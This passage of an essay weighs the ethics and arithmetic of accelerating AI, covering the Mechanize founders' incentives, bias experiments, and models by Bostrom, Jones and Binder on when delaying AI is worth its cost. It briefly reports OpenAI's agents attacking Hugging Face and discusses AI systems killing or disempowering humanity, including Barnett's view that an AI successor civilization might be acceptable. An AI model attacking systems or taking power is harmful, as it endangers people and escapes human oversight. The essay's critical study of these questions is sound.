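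When Mechanize launched, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote, in a reaction collected by thezvi, that trying to do the most valuable thing is very close to doing the most harmful one, and that no rule is flexible enough to keep the two apart. He advised people to take hold of powerful levers over AI "only in proportion to how well-grounded your motivations are". On his view, a person's motive matters because it affects what they will do next, even if it doesn't change the value of what they have already done.

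### Why total wages are not the social gain

Investors can use the $60 trillion in yearly wages cited in the announcement to gauge roughly how much employers might spend on replacing workers, but the figure is a poor measure of the good that automation would do.

Suppose a firm pays someone $60,000 a year to process insurance claims, and an AI system can do the same work for $20,000. The firm switches and gains $40,000. The worker finds another job at $45,000, so he loses $15,000. Society's net gain is $25,000, less than half of his old wage.

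Let w be the old wage, c the cost of the AI and v the value of what the worker does next. The firm gains w − c and the worker's income changes by v − w. Adding these gives v − c, so the old wage cancels out. Society gets the same insurance work as before, plus $45,000 worth of other work from the worker, and uses up $20,000 in chips, electricity and engineering.

This assumes that pay reflects the value of the work and that the AI's $20,000 price equals what it costs to run. If half of that price is profit for the AI company, its owners gain $10,000 and the social gain rises to $35,000. Passing the insurer's savings on to customers changes who gains but not the total, unless lower prices also increase sales.

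Suppose the switch also exposes strangers to an expected harm of $30,000, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of $30 million in damage. The firm pays nothing for imposing this risk.

| Case | Firm | Worker | Third parties | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next job pays $45,000, no outside harm | +$40,000 | −$15,000 | $0 | +$25,000 |
| Next job pays $45,000, outside harm of $30,000 | +$40,000 | −$15,000 | −$30,000 | −$5,000 |
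| No next job, no outside harm | +$40,000 | −$60,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| No next job, outside harm of $30,000 | +$40,000 | −$60,000 | −$30,000 | −$50,000 |

The firm makes the same profit in every row, so its profit can't reveal whether society gained or lost.

The rows in which the worker finds no next job are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assign no value to his free time. If he would value a year off at $25,000, perhaps because he has small children, society as a whole gains $5,000 even though he loses $35,000.

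Full automation would leave almost nobody with another job to go to, but it could also make AI very cheap. If the AI in the example cost $2,000, the firm would gain $58,000 and society $23,000. So the founders can expect both the end of paid work and a large social gain without contradicting themselves. The worker would still lose $35,000 and would depend on somebody else to pass part of the gain on to him.

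Profit can also understate the good a developer does. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. An optimistic AI developer can fairly say that his income may be a small fraction of what he contributes.

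But Nordhaus's estimate leaves out harms that nobody pays for, which are the ones that worry the critics. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue and no company could pay the damages.

### What competition permits

Someone who claims to be entitled to the opportunity doesn't need to measure the good. He can say that the work is legal, that a customer wants it, and that he needs nobody's permission. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, offers a careful defence of profit-seeking that sounds similar but has a condition.

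In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath begins by noting that competition looks bad by everyday standards. A petrol station owner who cuts his prices knows that he is hurting the owner across the street, and he wouldn't want the same done to him. Heath compares him to a football player about to score, who isn't supposed to stop and ask how he would feel if the other team scored. Society tolerates the rivalry because of what it produces.

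Markets should produce Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. Economists have proved that markets reach this state under ideal conditions, which include full information, no dominant firms, and no side effects that prices don't reflect. Heath argues that people in business may pursue profit because doing so leads to an efficient result when these conditions hold.

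The conditions often don't hold. A seller may know about a defect that the buyer can't see, or a factory may pollute a river without paying the people downstream. These are market failures, and the permission doesn't cover them. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) sums up Heath's rules in the motto "Do not exploit market failures." Managers should minimize unpriced harm, and they shouldn't take advantage of a customer's ignorance or lobby against regulation meant to correct a market, even if the law lets them. *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016) points out that a market failure can let shareholders get richer without making the economy more efficient. The firm in the second row of the table is an example.

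Heath's approach clears the founders of the common charge that they wrong the workers their software replaces. A clerk who loses his job to cheaper software has lost to a competitor, as a petrol station might lose to one across the street, and Heath allows that. But if more capable agents make a catastrophe more likely, the added risk to bystanders is an unpriced harm, and a developer can't excuse it by saying that his work is legal. Heath would require him to keep the risk as low as he reasonably could, but not to eliminate it, so careful work might still pass that test.

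Endörfer and Larue think even the permission to compete allows too much. They imagine two apple growers in a perfectly competitive market. Ann grows red apples, Bob grows blue ones, and buyers come to prefer blue. The price of red apples collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. Nobody has exploited a market failure. The market was efficient before the change and is efficient after it, so nobody can defend Ann's death by pointing to a gain in efficiency.

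Heath replies that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to its losers. The state can also redistribute income to someone like Ann without abandoning markets. Endörfer and Larue answer that redistribution takes money from Bob, who may end up giving back more than he gained from the market. Heath had recommended markets partly because they avoid this kind of conflict by making some people better off without making others worse off.

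Full automation makes Ann's fate less contrived than it now seems in a country with decent welfare payments, because nearly everyone who lives on wages would be in her position at about the same time. The money to support them would have to come from whoever owned the machines. A defence that lets competitors ruin one another because the state will look after the losers is weaker if the state may be unable to do so.

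Endörfer and Larue also object that Heath's rules require knowledge that people in real markets don't have. An engineer would need to estimate how much his training tasks add to a risk when AI researchers can't agree on its overall size. Endörfer and Larue suggest a more modest rule, which lets people trade to mutual benefit as long as they don't discriminate unfairly or exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. An optimistic developer could accept this rule and carry on as before, because he doesn't foresee the harm. His defence depends on whether he would foresee it if nobody were paying him.

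### How taking a side changes people's judgement

Some of the best evidence on this comes from a mock lawsuit. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave both students in each pair the same 27 pages about a road accident. One student played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both tried to guess what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close.

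In one study of 160 students, those playing plaintiffs guessed on average that the judge had awarded $38,953, while those playing defendants guessed $24,426. The actual award was $30,560. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the students could not have picked the side they already thought was right.

In 1995 the group varied when students learned their roles. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who read the file first. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people giving more weight to facts that help their side. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports largely the same results from a repeat of the experiment in a computer laboratory.

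Training does not seem to remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also found it in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier findings that lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and to judge what is fair in their own client's favour.

A fairly simple remedy is to have people list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the case with 98 MBA students and asked about half of them to do this before making their guesses. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $4,676 among those who made lists and $21,783 among those who didn't. Only 4% of pairs failed to settle with the lists, compared with 35% without them.

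There were only 49 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Simply telling students about the bias had not worked. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

Unlike these students, AI staff choose their side, often after reading about the subject for years. An engineer who agrees with his employer may have taken the job because he already agreed. But the students knew that a judge had already ruled and that their guesses could be wrong by a definite amount. An engineer who underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may work for decades without being corrected. So the experiments suggest which way his errors will tend to go, but don't show how large they are.

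### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a comfortable belief by not checking it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. Of the 19 students who saw all the amounts, 74% chose $5 each.

Another 32 students could see only their own payment, $6 or $5. Taking the $6 would hurt the stranger for half of them and help the stranger for the other half. They could click a button to find out which, for free, but 44% chose not to. Among those whose choice of $6 would hurt the stranger, fewer than 40% took the fair option.

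These groups were small, but later work supports the result. Linh Vu and colleagues combined many such experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), covering more than 33,000 decisions. When people could avoid the information, about 40% did, and the share of unselfish choices was about 16 percentage points lower than when everyone had it.

People who work on AI capabilities have many chances to stay ignorant. An engineer who sells training tasks never has to find out what else the customer's model learned from them, or what the customer did with the model. Knowing is harder for him than it was in the experiment, because he can't press a button to learn whether AI ends in catastrophe. But he can find out how often models cheat his graders and read a customer's incident reports. If he avoids doing so, his optimism is harder to call reasonable.

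### The mouse experiment and its critics

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether trading itself makes people behave worse. They offered students in Bonn money in exchange for the death of a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would have killed if there had been no experiment, so anyone who turned down the money saved a mouse.

Several hundred students took part. Of those who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 and let the mouse die. Others played sellers who each had a mouse and could bargain with a buyer over how to split €20, knowing that any deal would kill the mouse. In one-to-one bargaining, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, and in a larger market 76% were. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Sellers in the larger market could also tell themselves that somebody else would trade anyway,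 an excuse that other research has studied.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir disputed this explanation. They found a similar pattern but attributed it mainly to repetition. The traders in the original experiment had several rounds to give in, while the students deciding alone had one. People who face the same temptation repeatedly may eventually give in even without a market.

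*Competition and Moral Behavior* (Huber et al., 2023), a much larger project, collected experimental designs from independent research teams and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, but the results varied considerably between designs. The mouse experiment is therefore weak evidence that working for a profit-seeking AI company corrupts anyone. If repetition was the real cause of its result, the experiment may still be relevant to AI staff, since an engineer who hesitated over his first release might not hesitate over his twentieth.

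### What AI staff stand to gain

The students in these experiments were playing for small sums or course credit. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay for that year averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. That October, current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

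Smaller companies can pay well too. If the whole sum that Google and Mechanize discussed had gone to shareholders, an early engineer with half a percent of Mechanize would have received $7.5 million for a stake worth $2.5 million at the April valuation. A deal to hire staff and license technology may not pay out that way, but the sums are large enough to change a person's life.

Shares probably affect an employee's judgement differently from salary. He receives his salary whether or not the company grows, but his shares gain value when investors expect it to grow. He usually comes to own the shares outright over several years, and in a private company he can often sell them only when the company arranges it. This gives him a lasting reason to hope that fast growth is harmless. A catastrophe would endanger his life as well as other people's, but if things go well he gains far more than they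 do.

Some people do act against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI backed down and he kept the shares. Few people would take that risk, and it would be unwise to rely on a whole workforce to do so.

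### Views older than the stake, and the incentives of safety work

The founders' doubts about AI risk seem to predate Mechanize, which is a good reply to the suspicion that money shaped those doubts. In April 2024, a year before Mechanize launched, Barnett used his running forum thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), to list the ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can, guided by evidence). He said these ideas also made him less likely to support heavy regulation.

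Tao Lin, who had talked to all three of Mechanize's founders over several years, said that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration. Oliver Habryka disagreed, and quoted a colleague, Jaime, who said he took AI risks seriously. But Jaime was not one of the founders, and a person can take AI risks seriously and still favor acceleration.

The mock lawsuit supports the founders, because students who read the file before they had a side were much more likely to settle, and Barnett had formed his opinions before he had a company. But a stake can also keep someone from changing his mind later. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the founders had to judge what that meant for AI risk while they owned part of a company that trained agents and that Google was about to make an offer for.

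Investors also select for optimists, because they fund people who already want to build AI quickly. Even if every founder came to their views honestly, the industry's confidence would partly reflect whom investors chose to fund.

This affects how much an outsider can learn from the optimists' opinion, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. As a made-up example, suppose an expert with no stake would call AI safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't. His calling it safe would triple the odds that it is. If owning shares in an AI company raised those figures to 95% and 70%, his calling it safe would raise the odds by only about a third. The shares weaken only his opinion as evidence, not any argument he gives, because others can check the argument for themselves.

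Optimists can fairly add that safety careers carry incentives too. A researcher funded by people worried about AI would risk his income, and might lose friends, if he persuaded them that there was little to fear. Barnett has complained that slowing AI down has become a "sacred" value for much of the effective altruism movement, and others in the movement could see from the abuse that followed the Mechanize launch how they might be treated if they changed their minds.

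The bias in the mock lawsuit affected both plaintiffs and defendants, so there is no reason to assume that people worried about AI are free of it. Grants rarely come close to what AI companies pay in shares, but many safety researchers now work for those companies and own shares. Their jobs depend on AI being dangerous, and the value of their shares depends on investors' confidence in their employer. The most convenient belief for them is that AI is very dangerous and their own company is handling it well.

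## Weighing the benefits of speed against the risk

Barnett's claim that delaying AI would cause deaths is fairly easy to check because it is mostly arithmetic. The answer depends on a few numbers and on whose lives we count.

### The break-even for people alive now

The calculation is simplest on the existing-people view. Suppose that advanced AI will either go well and prevent most deaths from disease and old age, or go badly and kill everyone. Its developers can launch it now or wait a year while safety research lowers the risk. We can then calculate how large that reduction must be to justify waiting. This assumes that delay would lower the risk, which some people doubt.

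Let p be the risk of catastrophe if they launch now, and d the amount by which a year's wait would reduce it. Let m be the share of people who die in a year, and s the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented. If the developers launch now, a share 1 − p of people survive to benefit. If they wait, the share is (1 − m × s) × (1 − p + d), because some people die in the meantime and the rest face a lower risk. Leaving out a tiny correction, waiting is better when

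d > m × s × (1 − p).

The factor 1 − p is there because the people who die during the wait would have benefited only if the launch had gone well.

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If the risk p is 15% and AI would otherwise prevent every death, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points, to below 14.35%, to save more lives than it loses in expectation.

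Nobody knows p to within 0.65 points, but the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay changes fairly little with p. It is 0.72 points if p is 5% and 0.53 points if p is 30%. People who disagree widely about the danger should therefore require nearly the same reduction. They need to argue about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, though a high risk leaves more room for reduction.

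The value of s is also open to dispute. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even falls to 0.32 points. It doesn't matter much that cures would take years to reach patients, because delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year, and people would die in that extra year. But s should leave out deaths that ordinary medicine would have prevented by then. One critic of the AI industry argued that if society spent the industry's $200 billion a year on longevity research, which gets less than $10 billion, it could have the cures with almost no risk of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who is far from optimistic about AI, answered that humanity is bad at turning money into medical progress on demand, and that AI would probably produce the cures sooner.

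Barnett made a similar calculation, supposing that AI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. At about 68 million deaths a year, he counted 680 million deaths against the pause, or 8.3% of everyone alive, while the one-point cut in risk would save 82 million lives on average. He added that even a two-year pause would lose more lives than it saved. The critic he was answering accepted the arithmetic but disputed the inputs. The critic had offered a low estimate of the risk because it was easy to defend, and expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more than one point a year.

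Barnett has also said that speeding up AI looks like the pragmatic choice for anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%. That doesn't follow, because a low risk supports speed only if it can't be reduced further without a long delay. If the risk is 10% and a year's work would bring it down to 9%, it is worth waiting the year.

People also differ widely from the average. An American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, or 0.22% a year, so a year's delay benefits him if it cuts a 15% risk by at least 0.19 percentage points. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year, as is common in the early eighties, would need a cut of more than four points. A year's delay that reduced the risk by half a point would therefore benefit the young man at the older person's expense.

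### Sevilla's hundred years

Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch with Besiroglu and stayed when the founders of Mechanize left, gave a more extreme example during the dispute over the launch. He wrote on X that he would not wait 100 years for AI even if waiting cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk a hundred times smaller. He added that he didn't think anyone faced this choice.

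Someone who counted only people alive now would refuse both offers. Almost none of those people would be alive in 100 years, so even a perfectly safe launch would come too late. Since Sevilla would consider the better offer, he must give some weight to people not yet born.

Shorter waits are harder to judge. Habryka posted an estimate from ChatGPT that 8% of the people now alive will die within ten years and 25% within twenty. If a ten-year wait cut the risk from 15% to 1%, the share who survived to benefit would be 91% (0.99 × 0.92), compared with 85% for launching at once, so waiting would be better. If the same reduction took twenty years, the share would be 74% (0.99 × 0.75), and launching at once would be better.

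The ten-year figure is about right, but the twenty-year one looks too high. Barnett uses figures from Our World in Data, which show about 63 million deaths a year now and 74 million in 2035. If deaths keep rising at that pace, about 1.5 billion people will die in the next twenty years. That number equals 18% of today's population, but it includes some children not yet born. A twenty-year wait would then give about 81%. That is still worse than launching at once, but by much less, and the longest wait worth accepting is about sixteen years.

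Habryka thinks any such rule has terrible consequences. Someone who will slow down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point is accepting a 1% risk every year for the sake of speed. After a century of this, humanity's chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The more exact threshold of 0.65 points gives a 52% chance, which hardly anyone would find reassuring.

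A commenter who is also worried about AI replied that people don't have to keep taking the gamble. If the aim is for as many living people as possible to have very long lives, nobody sensible would repeat a bet that will probably kill them all. He also didn't expect any later technology to offer the same trade between human survival and longer life. This seems right for AI, because a successful launch happens once. Habryka's calculation would apply to someone who used the same rule for every later dangerous invention.

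The same commenter argued that the existing-people view supports far more caution than those who use it think. Given how dangerous he thinks AI is, he would favour waiting about ten years before building anything far beyond human ability. In the meantime, people could use AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, under tight control, for safety research and perhaps for medicine. He thought there was about a 7% chance that the world would do even as much as this view requires. To argue from "only living people count" to "as fast as possible", an optimistic developer must also assume that delay adds little safety.

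### What wealth is worth

The break-even is based only on lives, but Mechanize also promised abundance in its announcement. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much danger people should accept to become richer.

In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption, meaning what people have to live on, by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones admits that he made up these risk figures. People should keep using the AI as long as

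δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Common estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. The cost of running the AI for a year is therefore 6% of the value of everyone's consumption and the gain is 10%, so it makes sense to begin. As people grow richer they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

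How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Jones uses a standard formula for the benefit u that a person gets from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Jones sets the value of death at zero, and the constant ū makes life better than that. The number γ measures how sharply the benefit of extra money falls as a person gets richer. With γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same benefit, however rich the person already is. If γ is above 1, the total benefit of income has an upper limit.

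With γ = 1, v reaches 10 only after forty years of growth, when people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the risk doubles to 2% a year, even people with γ = 1 should never switch the AI on, because 6 × 2% is more than 10%.

In a richer version of the model, all the risk comes at the moment people first use the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without medical progress that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

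| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at exactly 1, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that most economists use higher values. At those values, even infinite wealth isn't worth an 8% risk, because well-being has a ceiling and people are already fairly close to it. Longer lives are worth much more, since a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a chance of dying from AI.

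This makes wealth a weak argument for an optimistic developer. With γ at 2, the risk that 10% growth alone could justify is slightly below even 5%, the median answer to the extinction question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. With γ at 3, it is far below 5%. The case for speed then rests mainly on medicine. Mechanize sold programming tasks to AI companies, so it could contribute to medicine only through what those companies' models later did for biology.

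Jones's results also differ between rich and poor. Poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so v is lower for them and they should accept more risk. A well-paid engineer in San Francisco is among those with the least to gain from abundance, unless he owns part of the company building the AI.

In the richer model, the only choices are to use AI now or never use it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until research has lowered the risk. In a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. An August 2025 correction to the calculations showed that pausing is best in some cases.

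### Risky surgery

Bostrom's paper is about when to launch AI. He thinks developing it is like a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die anyway if nobody finds a treatment for ageing. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

He first compares life expectancy with and without AI. A person alive today has about 40 years left on average. If AI-driven medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

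Bostrom's 97% figure comes from a comparison with never launching at all, and it treats the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one. He is not recommending that risk, and he notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of humanity. Jones's model has the same limitation, which he says could lead to more cautious limits if people care about the difference.

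Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying in the meantime. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

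| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the danger is great and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast.

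The delays are too short, however, because the model overstates how quickly people die. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. At that rate, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, but the real figure is about 8%. Most deaths come later, when today's young people are old, so far fewer people would die in the first years of waiting than he assumes.

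This can change the answer a great deal. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months. With a death rate of 0.9%, roughly what people now alive will face in ten years, the delay becomes nearly ten years. With a starting risk of 5%, it would still be best to launch at once. So even if Bostrom's general approach is right, the table can make impatience look more reasonable than it is for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial.

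If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero.

Bostrom thinks a delay would do the most good after researchers have a working system but before they release it. They can then test the system directly and use it to help with the safety work, rather than guessing what advanced AI will be like. He expects the risk to fall very fast for some weeks or months, then more slowly for about a year, after which progress becomes hard again. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause, usually for between a few months and a few years, before deploying it fully.

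A company like Mechanize would help with only half of this. It speeds up progress toward advanced AI, but its customers decide whether to pause before deploying it, and they are under pressure from their rivals. Bostrom writes that any lead the frontrunner has is a small number of months. If competition leaves no time for the pause, there is much less reason to speed up progress beforehand. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways an attempt to impose a pause could backfire.

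Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the paper leaves out outcomes worse than death. A small group might use obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever, and people who no longer age could suffer for a very long time. If such a life would be as bad as the successful outcome is good, a 5% chance of it should count as much as a 10% chance of death. Someone replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines did everything better, though that wouldn't stop people who enjoy power for its own sake.

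### Counting people who do not exist yet

Many of the same readers objected to counting only the living. One of them pointed out that existing people want the world to go on after them, so an analysis of their interests should include this wish. Bostrom replied that he considers the existing-people view only one reasonable part of a more complicated morality, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies.

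If future generations count in full, the deaths of people now alive are a tiny part of the total. Delay is still dangerous, because something else might destroy civilization before AI arrives. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this background danger against the risk of launching AI. The break-even formula still works if m × s now stands for the yearly chance of an extinction that successful AI would have prevented.

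Suppose, for example, that this chance is 0.1% a year and p is 15%. A year's delay is then worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.085 percentage points, an eighth of what the existing-people view requires. Sevilla's hundred-year wait also becomes worthwhile. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving the century without AI and a 99% chance of surviving the launch that follows. Overall, that is still 90% after rounding, compared with 85% for launching now. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to run even higher risks.

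When Jones gave more weight to the future, the highest acceptable risk of extinction fell, as one would expect, if there was no medical progress, but it rose above 90% if AI also halved the death rate. In a simpler version, doubling everyone's lifespan permanently doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up all their welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

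That conclusion assumes the choice is between building AI now and never building it. If researchers could make AI safe within a century, waiting would deprive only a few generations of the longer lives, and everyone born afterwards would still get them. Someone who cares about the distant future has little reason to risk it to get the cures early.

Barnett makes a different argument against delay. As he describes it, the usual case for delay is that extinction would destroy almost everything of value in the future, while a delay would only postpone it. Since slowing AI would reduce the risk of extinction, its proponents conclude that it is worth doing even if people alive now lose a great deal. Barnett thinks this would be a good argument about an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But he argues that if AI systems killed or disempowered humanity, the AI systems would still exist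 and might build a flourishing civilization of their own.

A utilitarian is supposed to care about welfare wherever it occurs, whether in a human or a machine. So Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species rather than on utilitarianism. This preference resembles that of a nationalist who cares more about the survival of his nation than about the people in it. Every generation of humans dies and leaves the world to others, and he doubts that leaving it to AI systems would be much worse. He does think the violent death of everyone alive would be a disaster for them. But once the distant future no longer decides the matter, he weighs the interests of living people, and he believes they make a strong case for speed.

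He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AI systems won't be conscious, or will pursue goals that produce less welfare. But he objects that people who favour delay seldom make this argument or give evidence for it.

One critic answered that Barnett was shifting the burden of proof, since nobody knows whether AI systems will have any moral value. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetric, because an AI civilization might be worth more than a human one, and that it is best to suspend judgement. But suspending judgement favours delay, because people who wait can still hand the world to AI systems later if they learn that the systems are conscious and have good lives, while nobody can reverse a takeover that proves to be a mistake.

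How AI systems came to power would also be evidence about what they value. If they had killed eight billion conscious beings to get control, that would suggest they care little about anyone's welfare, including that of other AI systems. Barnett's optimism about successors is more plausible if the handover is peaceful, as he hopes, but the usual case for delay is mostly about a violent takeover.

Other critics accepted the charge. They said that people have no standard except their own values, and that they share far more of these with their grandchildren than with an AI. Barnett answered that future AI systems will learn from human writing and human training, so they may not be as alien as these critics assume. He also suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we know that people from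 another continent can be happy or miserable whatever they value, but we don't know whether an AI can.

Barnett imagined two futures to show that most people don't care very much about the species. In one, everyone alive enjoys 100 years of utopia and dies peacefully, and then conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the first, and he is probably right. But the example shows only that people wouldn't accept torture to preserve the species. A more revealing test would give everyone the same 100 good years in both futures and ask whether they would like humans to follow them. Most would presumably say yes, and some would accept a certain amount of risk or delay for it.

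### Whether the patients agreed

A more favourable balance of benefits and risks would not satisfy everyone, because people who build AI expose billions of others to danger without asking them, whereas a surgeon asks the patient before operating. One of Bostrom's readers objected that his analysis leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's wishes.

A developer might reply that people would agree if they understood what they stood to gain. One reader asked Barnett whether his dying relatives would consent to risking the extermination of humanity to save themselves, and expected them to refuse. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58, an age at which early cures would be welcome, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who rates the risk as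 high as he does would not agree to the operation, even if they shared all of Bostrom's other assumptions.

The gamble is also not in everyone's interest, even if people agree on the risk. In the earlier example, where a year's wait cut the risk by half a point, launching at once was better for the old man and worse for the young one. The young man could fairly say that other people were endangering him for their own benefit.

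The best reply is that delay also affects people who never agreed to it. A woman with incurable cancer hasn't consented to a pause that would deprive her of a treatment. If every available policy results in the deaths of some people who didn't agree to it, requiring unanimous consent rules out every policy. Many people still think it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to rescue them, but Barnett sees little moral difference between the two.

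Even on his view, it matters who decides. A legislature can permit a risky technology, such as nuclear power, on behalf of people who would each have chosen differently, and voters can replace the legislators if they dislike the result. Three founders and their investors have no such authority. They can say that governments have so far allowed the work, which counts for something. It would count for more if legislators had considered the risk of extinction and decided to permit the work, and for less if AI companies had lobbied to stop them from considering that risk.

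### Relatives and strangers

Sevilla's remarks caused a separate quarrel over whether someone working on AI may put his own family first. He had written that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI. He said it might make a big difference to some of his older relatives whether the boom came in ten years or twenty. He told critics that he also cared about the wider world and had turned down opportunities at major AI labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. But he was frustrated that people expected him to pretend he didn't love some people more than others.

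Jeff Kaufman, another participant, partly agreed with him. He couldn't recall any effective altruist arguing that people should care no more for their families than for strangers. A different commenter thought favoring one's family was fine in private life but not in certain jobs. A politician, for example, shouldn't give a law's effect on his own mother more weight than its effect on any other constituent. The commenter said working on AI might bring the same duty of impartiality, because it imposes serious risks on people who haven't agreed to them.

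Someone else replied that Sevilla could not benefit his relatives in particular, because if AI goes well, it goes well for everyone alive. They added that nobody objects when a politician says he wants a better world for his children. On this reading, Sevilla had only expressed the existing-people view in a personal way.

That is a good reply to the charge of favouritism in the ordinary sense, but a problem remains because people of different ages want different things from AI. Suppose a developer thinks mainly of elderly relatives whose chance of dying in a given year averages 3%. With p at 15%, he would refuse any delay that cut the risk by less than 2.55 points a year, about four times the break-even for humanity as a whole. A developer who thought only of his small children would make the opposite mistake and ask the old to wait too long. Each developer's relatives would get only what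 other people their age also got, but he would still be choosing how much danger everyone else faced.

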